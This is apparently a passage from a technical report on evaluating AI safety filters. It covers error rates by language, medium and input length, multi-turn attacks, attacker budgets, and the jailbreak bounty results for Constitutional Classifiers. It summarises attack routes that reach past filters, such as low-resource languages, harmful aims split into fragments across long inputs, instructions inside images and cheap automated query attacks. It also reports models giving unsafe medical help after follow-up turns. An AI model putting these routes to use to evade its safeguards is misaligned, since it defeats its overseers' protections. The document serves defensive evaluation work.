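Seven of the eight guards did worse when both texts were in an African language than when both were in English. Language does not explain all of the low scores, because the first five guards in the table apply their own fixed policies and could disagree with the test's rules even in English. The last three use the policy supplied to them. For the largest of these, translating the policy as well as the conversation lowered the score by another 30 percentage points, so the policy's language is a separate condition.

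If about half of the test conversations broke a rule, a program that flagged every conversation would score 67 percent. Only two of the eight guards, DynaGuard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, clearly beat that score when both texts were in an African language.

The models' average error rate also varied by language. With both texts translated, it was 24 percent in Swahili, 32 percent in Zulu, 42 percent in Luganda and 44 percent in Nyanja. The Nyanja figure is based on only 39 conversations. The quality checks had removed most of the Nyanja and Igbo cases and all of the Tumbuka cases because the translations were too poor, which left the least evidence, or none, for the languages that were hardest to translate.

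PolyGuard and CultureGuard missed a larger share of violations in English than in any other language tested. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that training for many languages may have weakened these guards in English. But CultureGuard also had its highest F1 in English, which is possible only if it raised far fewer false alarms there. It may flag more text, harmful or not, in languages it handles less well. F1 combines missed violations and false alarms, so a guard's F1 in Zulu doesn't show whether it recognises harm or just flags more Zulu text.

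### Misses and false blocks by language

HaloGuard's developers reported the two kinds of error separately, using a public test set in 17 languages. They grouped the results by region, but the set's only Indian language is Hindi and its only Southeast Asian language is Thai. The two versions of the guard have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters:

| Language | False-block rate, 0.8B | Miss rate, 0.8B | False-block rate, 4B | Miss rate, 4B |
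|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Ten other European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Average | 23.9% | 1.9% | 19.2% | 2.5% |

The smaller version blocked about two-thirds of the harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai and missed far more of the harmful ones than in English. Neither problem is visible in the average, because ten of the 17 languages are European languages in which the guard did well.

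Comparisons between languages need an English figure from the same test. The smaller version of the guard blocked 22.1 percent of harmless English prompts in this test, but an average of only 4.3 percent on seven English benchmarks. Every other language in the table looks bad next to the 4.3 percent figure, but much of that difference comes from the test set rather than the language.

The developers attribute the poor results in Hindi and Thai mainly to too few harmful training examples, and write that the Indian and Southeast Asian groups had the smallest shares of them. But by their own figures, harmful examples made up 28.7 and 30.1 percent of the training data for those groups, compared with 25 to 28 percent for the East Asian, Arabic-script and European groups, where the guard did much better.

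*HaloGuard 1.0* gives no error rates for the seven African languages in the training data. The developers also had trouble checking the training examples. In a trial with Amharic, an automatic checker wrongly rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful prompts, so they switched off that check for Amharic and some other African languages.

### CREST's case for transfer

A guard may not need training data in every language if what it learns in one carries over to others. Bansal and Mishra designed CREST to rely on this. They started from XLM-R, an existing language model trained on ordinary text in 100 languages. They translated MultiJail into all 100 and used XLM-R to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. They then averaged the lists for each language and used a clustering algorithm on the averages to sort the languages into eight groups of similar ones. Finally, they trained the guard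 on safety examples in 13 languages, with at least one from each group.

Averaged over six benchmarks, the larger version of CREST had an F1 of 86.3 percent in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 percent in 11 low-resource languages that were not among the 13. The researchers also compared transfer with direct training. On Assamese benchmarks, a guard trained in Assamese scored 84.7 percent and one trained in Hindi scored 83.9 percent. On Sindhi benchmarks, the Sindhi-trained guard scored 85.6 percent and the Hindi-trained one scored 86.1 percent.

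Bansal and Mishra describe the guard CREST as supporting 100 languages, but their main results give separate scores for only 17. The non-English tests in those results were all machine translations, as was the non-English training data, so the scores may be higher than they would be on text by native speakers. On IndicSafe, a dataset with annotations that reflect Indian norms, the larger version scored only slightly lower in Indian languages (81.8 percent) than on an English translation (84.9 percent). On another dataset built around cultural differences, it scored 56.8 percent, well below several other guards.

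A filter can also miss many harmful prompts despite a high F1 score. Both versions of CREST scored about 93 percent on MultiJail across its ten languages. Every prompt in MultiJail is labeled harmful, so a program that blocked everything would score 100 percent. With no harmless prompts, F1 equals 2c / (1 + c), where c is the share of harmful prompts caught. A score of 93.3 percent means c is about 87.5 percent, so CREST missed about one harmful prompt in eight.

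These findings are hard to compare with UbuntuGuard's, because Abdullahi and colleagues did not test CREST. CREST's benchmarks consist largely of openly harmful requests, whereas UbuntuGuard tests whether a filter can tell if an assistant's reply broke a detailed local rule. The ability to recognise a request for bomb-making instructions may well carry over between languages more easily than the ability to apply a policy on health misinformation in Nigeria.

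HaloGuard was trained on Thai and performed badly in it, while CREST had no safety training in Thai and scored 84.7 percent, close to its English result. This suggests that the presence of a language in the safety training data is a poor guide to performance in that language, although the tests differ, so the results do not show that CREST is the better guard for Thai. Transfer from other languages is a sound way to build a guard for languages with little data, but the developer still has to test the guard in each language.

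### Stating a rate for each language

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, recommends reporting results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, and by type of harm. It advises against a single aggregate score and asks developers to validate automated graders separately in each language. It also recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately, because it is unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, the classifiers around it, or both.

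Nobody can test all of the world's 7,000 or so languages in depth, so the brief proposes that developers test some fully, test others more lightly, and hold the rest to a minimum level of safety. Tests of jailbreaks should cover more languages than tests of ordinary use, since an attacker can pick a language that few customers write in. The brief describes emerging practices and gives no evidence of how many companies follow them. It also cites the Stanford study as evidence that safety can weaken outside English, but doesn't mention that some configurations were weakest in English.

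An average over languages, weighted by traffic, is the right figure for estimating total misses among ordinary users, but not for judging the risk from an attacker who can use a translation program. Such an attacker could write in Thai, where the larger HaloGuard model's miss rate is 12.0 percent, compared with an average of 2.5 percent. Similarly, for someone who writes only in Hindi, the rate of false blocks in Hindi matters much more than the average. A developer should therefore publish both error rates for each language and point out the worst ones next to any average.

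A developer who reports the worst observed miss rate should also report the sample size, because the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. Suppose a filter's true miss rate is 5 percent in all of 20 languages, and the developer tests 100 harmful prompts in each. By chance alone, the worst language will typically show a miss rate of about 9 percent.

Small samples can also hide a language in which the filter performs poorly. If a filter misses none of 39 harmful prompts, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its miss rate is still 7.4 percent. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence that the bounds for all 20 languages hold at once can divide the 5 percent chance of error equally among them, which means calculating each bound at 99.75 percent confidence. If the filter again misses nothing, reaching the same 7.4 percent bound then takes about twice as many prompts per language.

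Even if measured accurately, a filter's worst miss rate covers only the languages the developer tested. If the filter accepts other languages, its miss rate could be higher in one of them, so the developer should list those languages as untested.

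## Images, audio, long inputs and long conversations

A filter that works in every language its users write can still fail when a request arrives as a picture, a recording or one sentence in a long document. An input's medium is the kind of data it contains, which may be text, images, audio, video or a file, such as a PDF, that combines several of these. Its format is its length and the number of turns in the conversation. Developers should state separately which media and which formats their claims cover, because a filter can read images well and still overlook harmful text in a long document.

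### Content that a filter never receives

*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) compares guard models for text and for images, but the text-only guards received only the text fields of each test case. If a user photographs a page of forbidden instructions and asks for an explanation, such a guard receives only the harmless question.

A harmless caption can turn a harmless photograph into a threat, and a filter that checks text and image separately would pass both. The same can happen with images alone. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, give the example of three pictures that together suggest an overdose: scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down.

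### Guard tests on images and video

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight dedicated guards and seven general models on text, images, audio, video and combinations of these. On average, the models caught 86 percent of harmful text inputs, 89 percent of harmful images and 90 percent of harmful audio clips, but only 42 percent of harmful videos without accompanying text. They caught 39 percent of inputs in which the text and image were each harmless alone but harmful together.

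To identify guards that flag nearly everything, the researchers replaced videos with blank ones, which a guard should pass. They also paired harmless images with wording that is common in image jailbreaks. The table shows five of the models:

| Model | Harmful videos caught | Blank videos flagged | Harmful combinations of harmless text and image caught | Harmless images with suspicious wording flagged |
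|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGuard | 98% | 55% | 51% | 84% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 8% | 0% | 73% | 74% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 26% | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 0% | 71% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 65% | 0% | 58% | 25% |

MultiGuard flagged 98 percent of harmful videos, but it also flagged more than half of the blank ones, so the 98 percent is weak evidence that it can recognise harmful video. GuardReasoner-Omni flagged harmless images with suspicious wording about as often as it flagged harmful combinations, and OmniGuard rarely flagged either.

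Lv and colleagues tested safety filters on sets of several images. Commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent caught between 10 and 30 percent of 287 harmful sets, and Llama Guard 4 caught 6 percent. The commercial services are designed for single images, so the researchers joined each set into one picture, which probably lowered the scores. GPT-5.4 caught 76 percent of the sets when the images were separate and 59 percent when they were joined. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94 percent but also flagged a third of the harmless sets. GPT-5.4 and Claude had helped to label the data, which may have raised their scores.

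### Failing to read and failing to judge

A guard can miss a harmful image because it doesn't recognise the content, or because it recognises the content but judges it safe. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) separated these failures using 60 pairs of images that differ in one small region, such as the colour of a traffic light. Three general models that read images judged whether a request, such as a question about crossing the road, was safe given the picture. A separate question checked whether the model had seen the difference.

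The three models together judged 78 unsafe images to be safe. In 61 of these cases, the model answered the question about the picture correctly, so better image recognition alone could have prevented at most 17 of the errors.

*Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports a similar problem with instructions written inside images. The researchers gave three models safety guidance and then 100 harmful instructions, either as text or within an image. The models carried out 0, 25 and 2 percent of the instructions given as text, and 52, 39 and 21 percent of those given in images. A model has to read an instruction to carry it out, so poor reading does not explain why the models followed the instructions in images.

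Poor handling of text can also make a model look safer than it is. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) describes tests in which users asked image generators for hateful picture stories over several turns. Two older generators completed fewer of the stories in Chinese, largely because they could not draw the text the stories needed.

For a separate filter, both kinds of failure are misses if the main model understands the input. The developer needs to tell them apart to fix the filter, but a customer needs the combined miss rate.

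### Speech and other sounds

The simplest way to filter speech is to run a text filter on a transcript, but a transcript leaves out sounds such as gunfire and doesn't show whether the speaker is a child or whether the voice imitates a public figure. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) introduces a test set of more than 10,000 clips that includes many such cases. On the speech portion, Gemini 3 classified about 36 percent of clips correctly and GPT-Audio about 29 percent. The paper's own guard, which combines a classifier for voices and sounds with a text classifier that reads the transcript, classified about 83 percent correctly.

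A verdict counted as correct only if the system classified both the voice and the content correctly, so these figures are not catch rates. The general models often recognised harmful content but missed the voice, and a filter that made this mistake might still block the clip. The researchers also kept only harmful clips that ordinary transcript moderation had not flagged. On another test set, made up of content-safety prompts read aloud, all three systems scored between 89 and 91 percent. The large differences therefore seem to come from voices and sounds rather than from the request being spoken.

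*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) tests models with the same unsafe prompts as text and as speech, and scores safety only when the model has understood the prompt. This isolates the model's judgement, but the resulting safety rate leaves out errors in understanding that would also occur in use.

Giving a judge the recording as well as the transcript doesn't always help. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) made 24,000 unsafe versions of 100 spoken dialogues, changing one turn each time. Audio models rated the dialogues from the recording, the transcript or both. The recordings contained evidence missing from the transcripts, but combining the two improved some models' judgements and interfered with others'.

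### Harmful text in a long input

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guards, counting strict and lenient settings separately. It placed short texts from safety benchmarks between neutral Wikipedia passages to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the guards caught 76 percent of harmful inputs at the shortest length but only 25 percent at the longest. Results on harmless inputs changed little on average, so a developer who monitored only false blocks could easily miss the decline.

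| Guard | Caught at 256 words | Caught at 4,096 words | Caught at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 88% | 80% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 26% | 15% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% |

WildGuard declined partly because it failed to give usable verdicts. At the longest length, the test program could not read about 40 percent of its outputs and counted them as errors.

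To test whether length itself was the problem, Chen and colleagues filled other inputs entirely with copies of the harmful text. The share caught fell only from 85 to 68 percent on these inputs, so most of the loss in the main test came from harmless text diluting the harmful text.

Some guards have trouble with much shorter inputs. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) studied a guard that compares each input with stored examples. Its AUC for harmful content was 0.74 on inputs of up to 256 tokens, but 0.55, close to guessing, on inputs over 1,000 tokens. Using stored examples of similar length and sampling several points in the input raised the AUC on the longer inputs to 0.83.

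A developer can also split a long input into pieces and block it if the guard flags any of them. When Chen and colleagues did this with pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on the input's length, the average F1 of six guards on their main test rose from 65 to 82 percent. This takes more computing, and every piece adds another chance of a false block. An input of 32,768 words makes 64 pieces of 512 words. If the guard wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless pieces, independently of each other, it would block about 6 percent of harmless inputs of that length.

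### An aim scattered through a long input

Splitting the input doesn't help if no single piece is harmful. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) divided each of 100 harmful requests into two to four incomplete fragments. They scattered the fragments through up to 64,000 tokens of book text and added a neutral request to combine the information. They tested the trained refusals of 15 models, not separate guards, and counted a response as safe unless it fully carried out the harmful request.

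When the harmful request appeared whole, an average of 100 percent of responses were safe with no surrounding text and 95 percent at 64,000 tokens. When the models had to infer the aim from fragments, the averages fell to 55 and 42 percent. Having to infer the aim therefore reduced safe responses more than the added text did. With fragmented requests at 64,000 tokens, 75 to 82 percent of GPT-5.2's responses were safe, depending on how the fragments fitted together, compared with 2 to 14 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's.

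The researchers also made harmless versions of the task to check whether models could put the fragments together. GPT-oss-20b did so at least 95 percent of the time, but at 64,000 tokens only 40 to 53 percent of its responses to the harmful versions were safe. This suggests it usually worked out the harmful aim but often failed to refuse.

The amount of reasoning a model does before answering also affects how often it responds safely. At 64,000 tokens, the share of safe responses from GPT-oss-120b rose from 12 percent at low effort to 40 percent at medium and 63 percent at high. A refusal rate measured at high effort may not hold for customers who choose a lower setting.

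Extra safety training improved results, but at a high cost in false refusals. Fu and colleagues compared a model with 7 billion parameters, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with two safety-tuned versions of it:

| Version | Safe when the request is whole | Safe when the aim must be inferred | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 34% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 100% | 82% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 55% | 36.4% |

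A developer who tested only whole requests would report 100 percent for both safety-tuned versions and miss the difference between them. The false refusals come from a separate set of harmless prompts. The results are for one small model and may not apply to larger ones.

### Risk that builds up over a conversation

A user can also spread a harmful aim over several turns. Let g(tᵢ) be a filter's risk score for turn tᵢ alone, and τ its threshold. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define conversational risk accumulation as a case in which

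maxᵢ g(tᵢ) < τ, although the conversation as a whole violates the policy.

A safety filter's claims about conversations also require that the risk be detectable from the conversation's history. For example, eight questions about a chemical process might each score between 0.1 and 0.3 when the threshold is 0.5. The filter passes them all, but the answers together make up a forbidden procedure. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would stop the conversation, along with many ordinary chemistry questions. A better solution is to score each turn together with the earlier ones.

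*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared harmful aims stated in a single query with the same aims pursued over a simulated conversation. All three models tested gave more harmful responses in the conversations. *SafeMT* (2025) reports that harmful responses also tend to increase with the number of turns in dialogues about images. Models were more likely to give such responses after they had described a sensitive image themselves.

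Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, tested whether models keep refusing across three fixed user turns in each of 500 medical scenarios. The user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for advice on medication. In the follow-up questions, the user pursues the same aim in other ways, such as asking what doctors usually prescribe. A response counted as unsafe if it gave practical help with the plan, such as recommending a drug or a dose. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and its labels agreed with those of two physicians on 94 percent of a sample.

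Eight models completed all 500 conversations. Across the models, 26 percent of responses were unsafe at the first turn, 63 percent at the second and 53 percent at the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe response, 61.4 percent later became unsafe. This share ranged from 24 percent for Grok 4.3 to 96 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

More turns give a model more chances to fail, but this doesn't explain the whole increase. When the first response was safe, 54 percent of conversations became unsafe at the second turn, about twice the rate at the first turn. The wording of the follow-ups probably contributed, since many would be ordinary requests for information if the user's first message were removed. A filter that checked only the latest turn would be unlikely to block them. Liu and colleagues' certified bounds for conversations also start from a safety rate per turn, so such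 bounds could be far too optimistic if that rate were measured only on opening turns.

### Tests that length can give away

A test of conversation filters can be misleading if its harmful and harmless conversations differ in length. Mishra and colleagues give the example of CoSafe, a set of 1,800 conversations. Every harmful conversation in it has three user turns and every harmless one has a single turn, so a program that only counted turns would separate them perfectly.

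The researchers therefore built a set of 1,200 conversations with eight user turns each, half harmful and half harmless, on matching topics. Small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard were almost perfect on a reworded version of this set when they read whole transcripts. These generated conversations seem easy for a guard that can read the whole conversation.

Another test used 972 conversations with three user turns each, and people wrote the attacks. Qwen3Guard's AUC was 0.997, but Llama Guard's was only 0.695. The harmful conversations came from CoSafe and the harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats, so a guard could still do well partly by detecting differences in style between the two sources.

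### What to state about medium and format

Developers should list which media a filter reads directly and which it reads only after conversion, such as speech that is first transcribed. They should also name the file types it accepts and say whether it checks images inside those files. The same details matter for an agent that works from screenshots.

The developer should name the combinations of media it tested, give both error rates for each, and say whether the filter judges the parts together. A list of media is not enough, because text, images, audio and video can occur in 15 combinations, counting each medium alone. Wang and colleagues tested nine of them. If users can send several images at once, the developer should test that separately.

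The developer should state the longest input tested, which may be much shorter than the longest the filter accepts, and give the miss rate at several lengths. *AprielGuard* (2025), the report on a guard model of that name, describes a separate test of inputs up to 32,000 tokens long. This gives customers a clear limit, but the test's 282 cases are too few for precise rates at each length. The developer should also say whether the harmful content in the test inputs was in one place or scattered.

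For conversations, the developer should state the largest number of turns tested and whether the filter judges single turns, a window of recent turns or the whole conversation. Some filters that read the whole conversation may drop the oldest turns once it reaches their length limit. The developer should state that limit too, because a user could reveal a harmful aim early and ask for the dangerous details after the filter has dropped that turn.

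## Attacker budgets

Gaps such as a conversation filter's forgotten early turns help only attackers who find them, and finding them takes effort. A claim that a filter withstood attack therefore needs an attacker budget, which has seven parts:

| Part of the budget | What a claim should specify |
|---|---|
| Time | Hours per attacker, as well as the total for all attackers |
| Attempts | How many queries an attacker may send for each harmful request |
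| Money | Spending on accounts, computing, hired help and jailbreaks bought from others |
| Skill | Experience in jailbreaking and, separately, in the subject, such as chemistry |
| Knowledge of the filter | Whether the attacker has seen the policy, the classifier's scores or the grading rules |
| Access | Chat, a programming interface (API), fine-tuning or the model's weights |
| Cost of a ban | How many blocked attempts lead to a ban, and what a new account costs |

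Access can matter more than the rest of an attacker's budget. An attacker who can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further, may weaken its refusals. One who has the weights can also run the model without any classifiers. Access can differ between customers too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards, so a claim about Fable's filters doesn't cover people who can use Mythos.

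Banning accounts makes repeated attempts slower and more expensive. Suppose a company bans an account after 20 blocked attempts, and a new account costs $10 and takes an hour to set up. An attacker who needs 1,000 attempts has to use 50 accounts, which cost $500 and take 50 hours to set up. Without bans, a script could send all 1,000 attempts in minutes.

### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

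Security evaluators have long had a way to combine such factors. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Their evaluators' manual, *CEM:2022* (Common Criteria, 2022), uses the term "attack potential" for an attack's difficulty. Evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) lists the range of points for each factor. The last column gives a possible counterpart for safety filters.

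| Factor | Fewest points | Most points | Counterpart for a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a week: 1 | Over six months: 19 | Hours of work |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 | Skill in jailbreaking and in the subject |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Known to a few insiders: 11 | Knowledge of the policy and classifiers |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access: 0 | At least a month of access, or 100 samples: 10 | Attempts possible before a ban or a patch |
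| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several specially made kinds: 9 | Attack software and computing power |

The manual notes that attackers can often substitute one factor for another, such as equipment for time, and tells evaluators to use the least demanding combination. It also recognizes that some attacks take too long to be possible. If a system changes its key every week and the attack takes two weeks, the window of opportunity is zero. A developer who updated a filter faster than attackers could break it would have the same protection.

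The manual states that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for each technology. It also says that motivation is hard to turn into a probability of attack, so the points measure only what an attack requires.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

Smartcard evaluators use a variant that scores finding an attack separately from carrying it out again. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) cites a script published on the internet as a case where this distinction matters. Evaluators still add the two scores to get the final rating.

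For example, experts in several fields might find a jailbreak after more than four months, using public information and standard equipment. Under O'Donoghue's figures, finding it scores 7 points for expertise, 6 for time and 1 for equipment, or 14 altogether. Any layman could then repeat it within a day, which adds 3 points for time and 2 for equipment. The total of 19 falls in the 16 to 20 range, so the filter would count as resistant to attackers with "Basic" potential, the lowest rated level.

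Once somebody publishes the jailbreak, only the 5 points for repeating it apply to the next attacker. Adding the two scores is reasonable for a smartcard if every attacker has to start from the beginning, but it overstates a filter's protection against people who copy a known jailbreak. A claim about a filter should give separate scores for finding a jailbreak and for repeating it.

O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at the industry body GlobalPlatform, lists further problems with applying smartcard ratings to connected devices. The ratings focus on physical attacks, and they were not designed for products that receive regular patches or for attacks with several parts. One real attack on the secure area of a phone's processor used four vulnerabilities, and finding each one scored only 6 to 8 points. Scored separately, none would earn a rating, but together they total 24 to 32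 points, which ranges from "Enhanced-Basic" to "High". The same question of whether to score steps separately or together arises when an attacker has to get past an input classifier, a trained refusal and an output classifier in turn.

Anthropic published a draft scale in 2026 for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It adds scores for how much a jailbreak helps attackers, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can obtain it. The last score is zero for a technique that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and it reaches the maximum when the technique is public. A jailbreak's severity can therefore change even if the filter doesn't. It also depends on what other tools can do. A jailbreak that made a model find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, but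 today it would score zero because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

### A thousand attempts

In the earlier example of a filter that misses 0.1 percent of harmful requests, an attacker had a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts. The same calculation for other numbers of attempts gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
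| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Real attempts are not independent. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so an input classifier that blocked a prompt will normally block an exact copy. Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose a filter lets through one in ten attempts at 1 percent of harmful requests and blocks every attempt at the rest. The average pass rate is still 0.1 percent, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at one randomly chosen request has only about a 1 percent chance of success. An attacker who will accept an answer to any of the requests can try a different random one each time, and their chance of at least one success is again 63 percent.

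Attackers also learn from their failures. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.01 percent chance of success per attempt, and after 500 failures finds a trick that raises it to 1 percent. The chance of success within 1,000 attempts is then 99.4 percent, compared with 9.5 percent at the starting rate.

An attacker's success rate at one budget is hard to predict from the rate at another. Gray Swan, for example, estimated an 8.5 percent success rate against GPT-6 Astra with 15 attempts per scenario. If the attempts were independent, that would mean about 0.6 percent per attempt and 45 percent after 100. The true rate after 100 could be much lower if most scenarios are impossible to break, or higher if attackers learn from earlier attempts. Developers should measure success at several numbers of attempts and say whether the attacker could adapt between them.

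### Anthropic's 3,000 hours in 2025

A claim about hours of attack can contain many conditions, as Anthropic's claims for its Constitutional Classifiers show. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers*, nobody found one jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten questions.

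The average is about 16 hours per person, which may be too short. In a later test of a system of the same generation, red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions, and Cunningham and colleagues report that these took an average of 27 hours each. Three thousand hours split among 183 people is also a different budget from 3,000 hours by one determined team, which could build on what it learned.

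The prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic then built a version with far fewer refusals and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Of these, 4.4 percent succeeded, compared with 86 percent when the model had no classifiers. This is a good result, but it comes from a fixed set of prompts, and the 3,000 hours of human effort were spent testing the prototype, not this version.

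In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a demonstration system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the next two, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be universal. Anthropic estimated the effort at about 3,700 hours, counting only the 339 people who passed at least one question. All 13,960 users spent more than 10,000 hours, so the total depends heavily on who counts as an attacker.

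Anthropic pointed out two ways its demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary service it could have responded to the attacks. Both points are fair, and an attacker budget stated only in hours omits them.

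### The 2026 claim, phrase by phrase

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues summarised the results for their improved system in a few phrases, each with a narrower meaning than a casual reader might assume:

| Phrase | How the researchers measured it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "over 1,700 hours" | An estimated 1,736 hours for all participants together, from logs of their activity | How long each attacker spent, and work done away from the system |
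| "0.05% refusal rate on production traffic" | The share of queries flagged during a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | How many flags were mistakes, and how many harmful queries passed |
| "no attack on this system" | About 198,000 attempts in a programme that paid for successful jailbreaks | Attackers outside the programme, later attacks and other versions |
| "all eight target queries" | Eight chosen questions about weapons | Attacks that answered six or seven, and every other subject |
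| "comparable in detail to an undefended model" | At least half of an unprotected model's score on a list of expected points | Less detailed answers that might still help, and whether the instructions work |

One participant found what the researchers call a high-risk vulnerability, an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions, which must mean six or seven. Finding it took 30 hours. If an attacker needs only one of those answers, the 30 hours are a better guide to the effort required than the 1,700.

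A language model graded the answers. Its instructions, printed in the 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers, were to look for a minimum number of expected topics and to consider technical depth and whether the answer gave concrete steps. These criteria measure detail, which is easier to check than whether the procedure would work. Some jailbreaks also make the model less competent. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and to 49 percent with the other. An attacker may therefore get a detailed answer that is wrong.

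The headline figures may overstate the improvement over the previous generation. The researchers compare the final design's 0.05 percent refusal rate with 0.38 percent for the 2025 system, but their implementation of that older design refused only 0.073 percent of live traffic. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038 and 0.036 percent.

The final system had one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If both systems were equally weak and every attempt were independent, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. The final system may well be stronger, but one vulnerability is too few to establish by how much. The improvement in running cost is much clearer, since the final system costs about 3.5 percent as much to run as the older design.

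### Results from outside the programme

A footnote in the same paper contains perhaps the best evidence on what a bounty programme can miss. Participants made 569,000 attempts against an earlier two-stage version of the filter and found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result for the programme's participants therefore did not hold for attackers in general.

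*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack cost $330 and used 660,000 queries, more than three times as many as all the participants in the 1,700-hour test combined. In the stronger of two set-ups, answers to a set of harmful biology questions scored an average of 68 percent on the researchers' scale, and 80 percent when they took the best of 50 attempts. The questions and grading differ from Anthropic's, so the result does not directly contradict the claim about eight questions, but it does show that an attack can cost little when the attacker can send queries freely. A developer who detected and banned accounts with unusual numbers of blocked queries could make such an attack far more expensive, so a claim should say whether the testers faced bans.

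Anthropic made a similar claim for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to a XOOMAR blog post, the company said that an external bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreaks. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to settle unless the developer has said in advance which subjects and how much detail an answer must include to count as a jailbreak.

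Another test that month looked for ordinary jailbreaks as well as universal ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack, making hundreds of thousands of attempts at 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories. Three judge models voted on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but more attacks succeeded than the overall figures suggest. The successful attacks could all be narrow jailbreaks, so the result is compatible with finding no universal one.

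### The UK red-team timings

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025 they had found one in every system they had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The times varied greatly. The figure for the stronger of the two providers comes from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a researcher whose team does this testing.

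| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Recent models from two providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, other harms and biological misuse | 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | About 5 hours |

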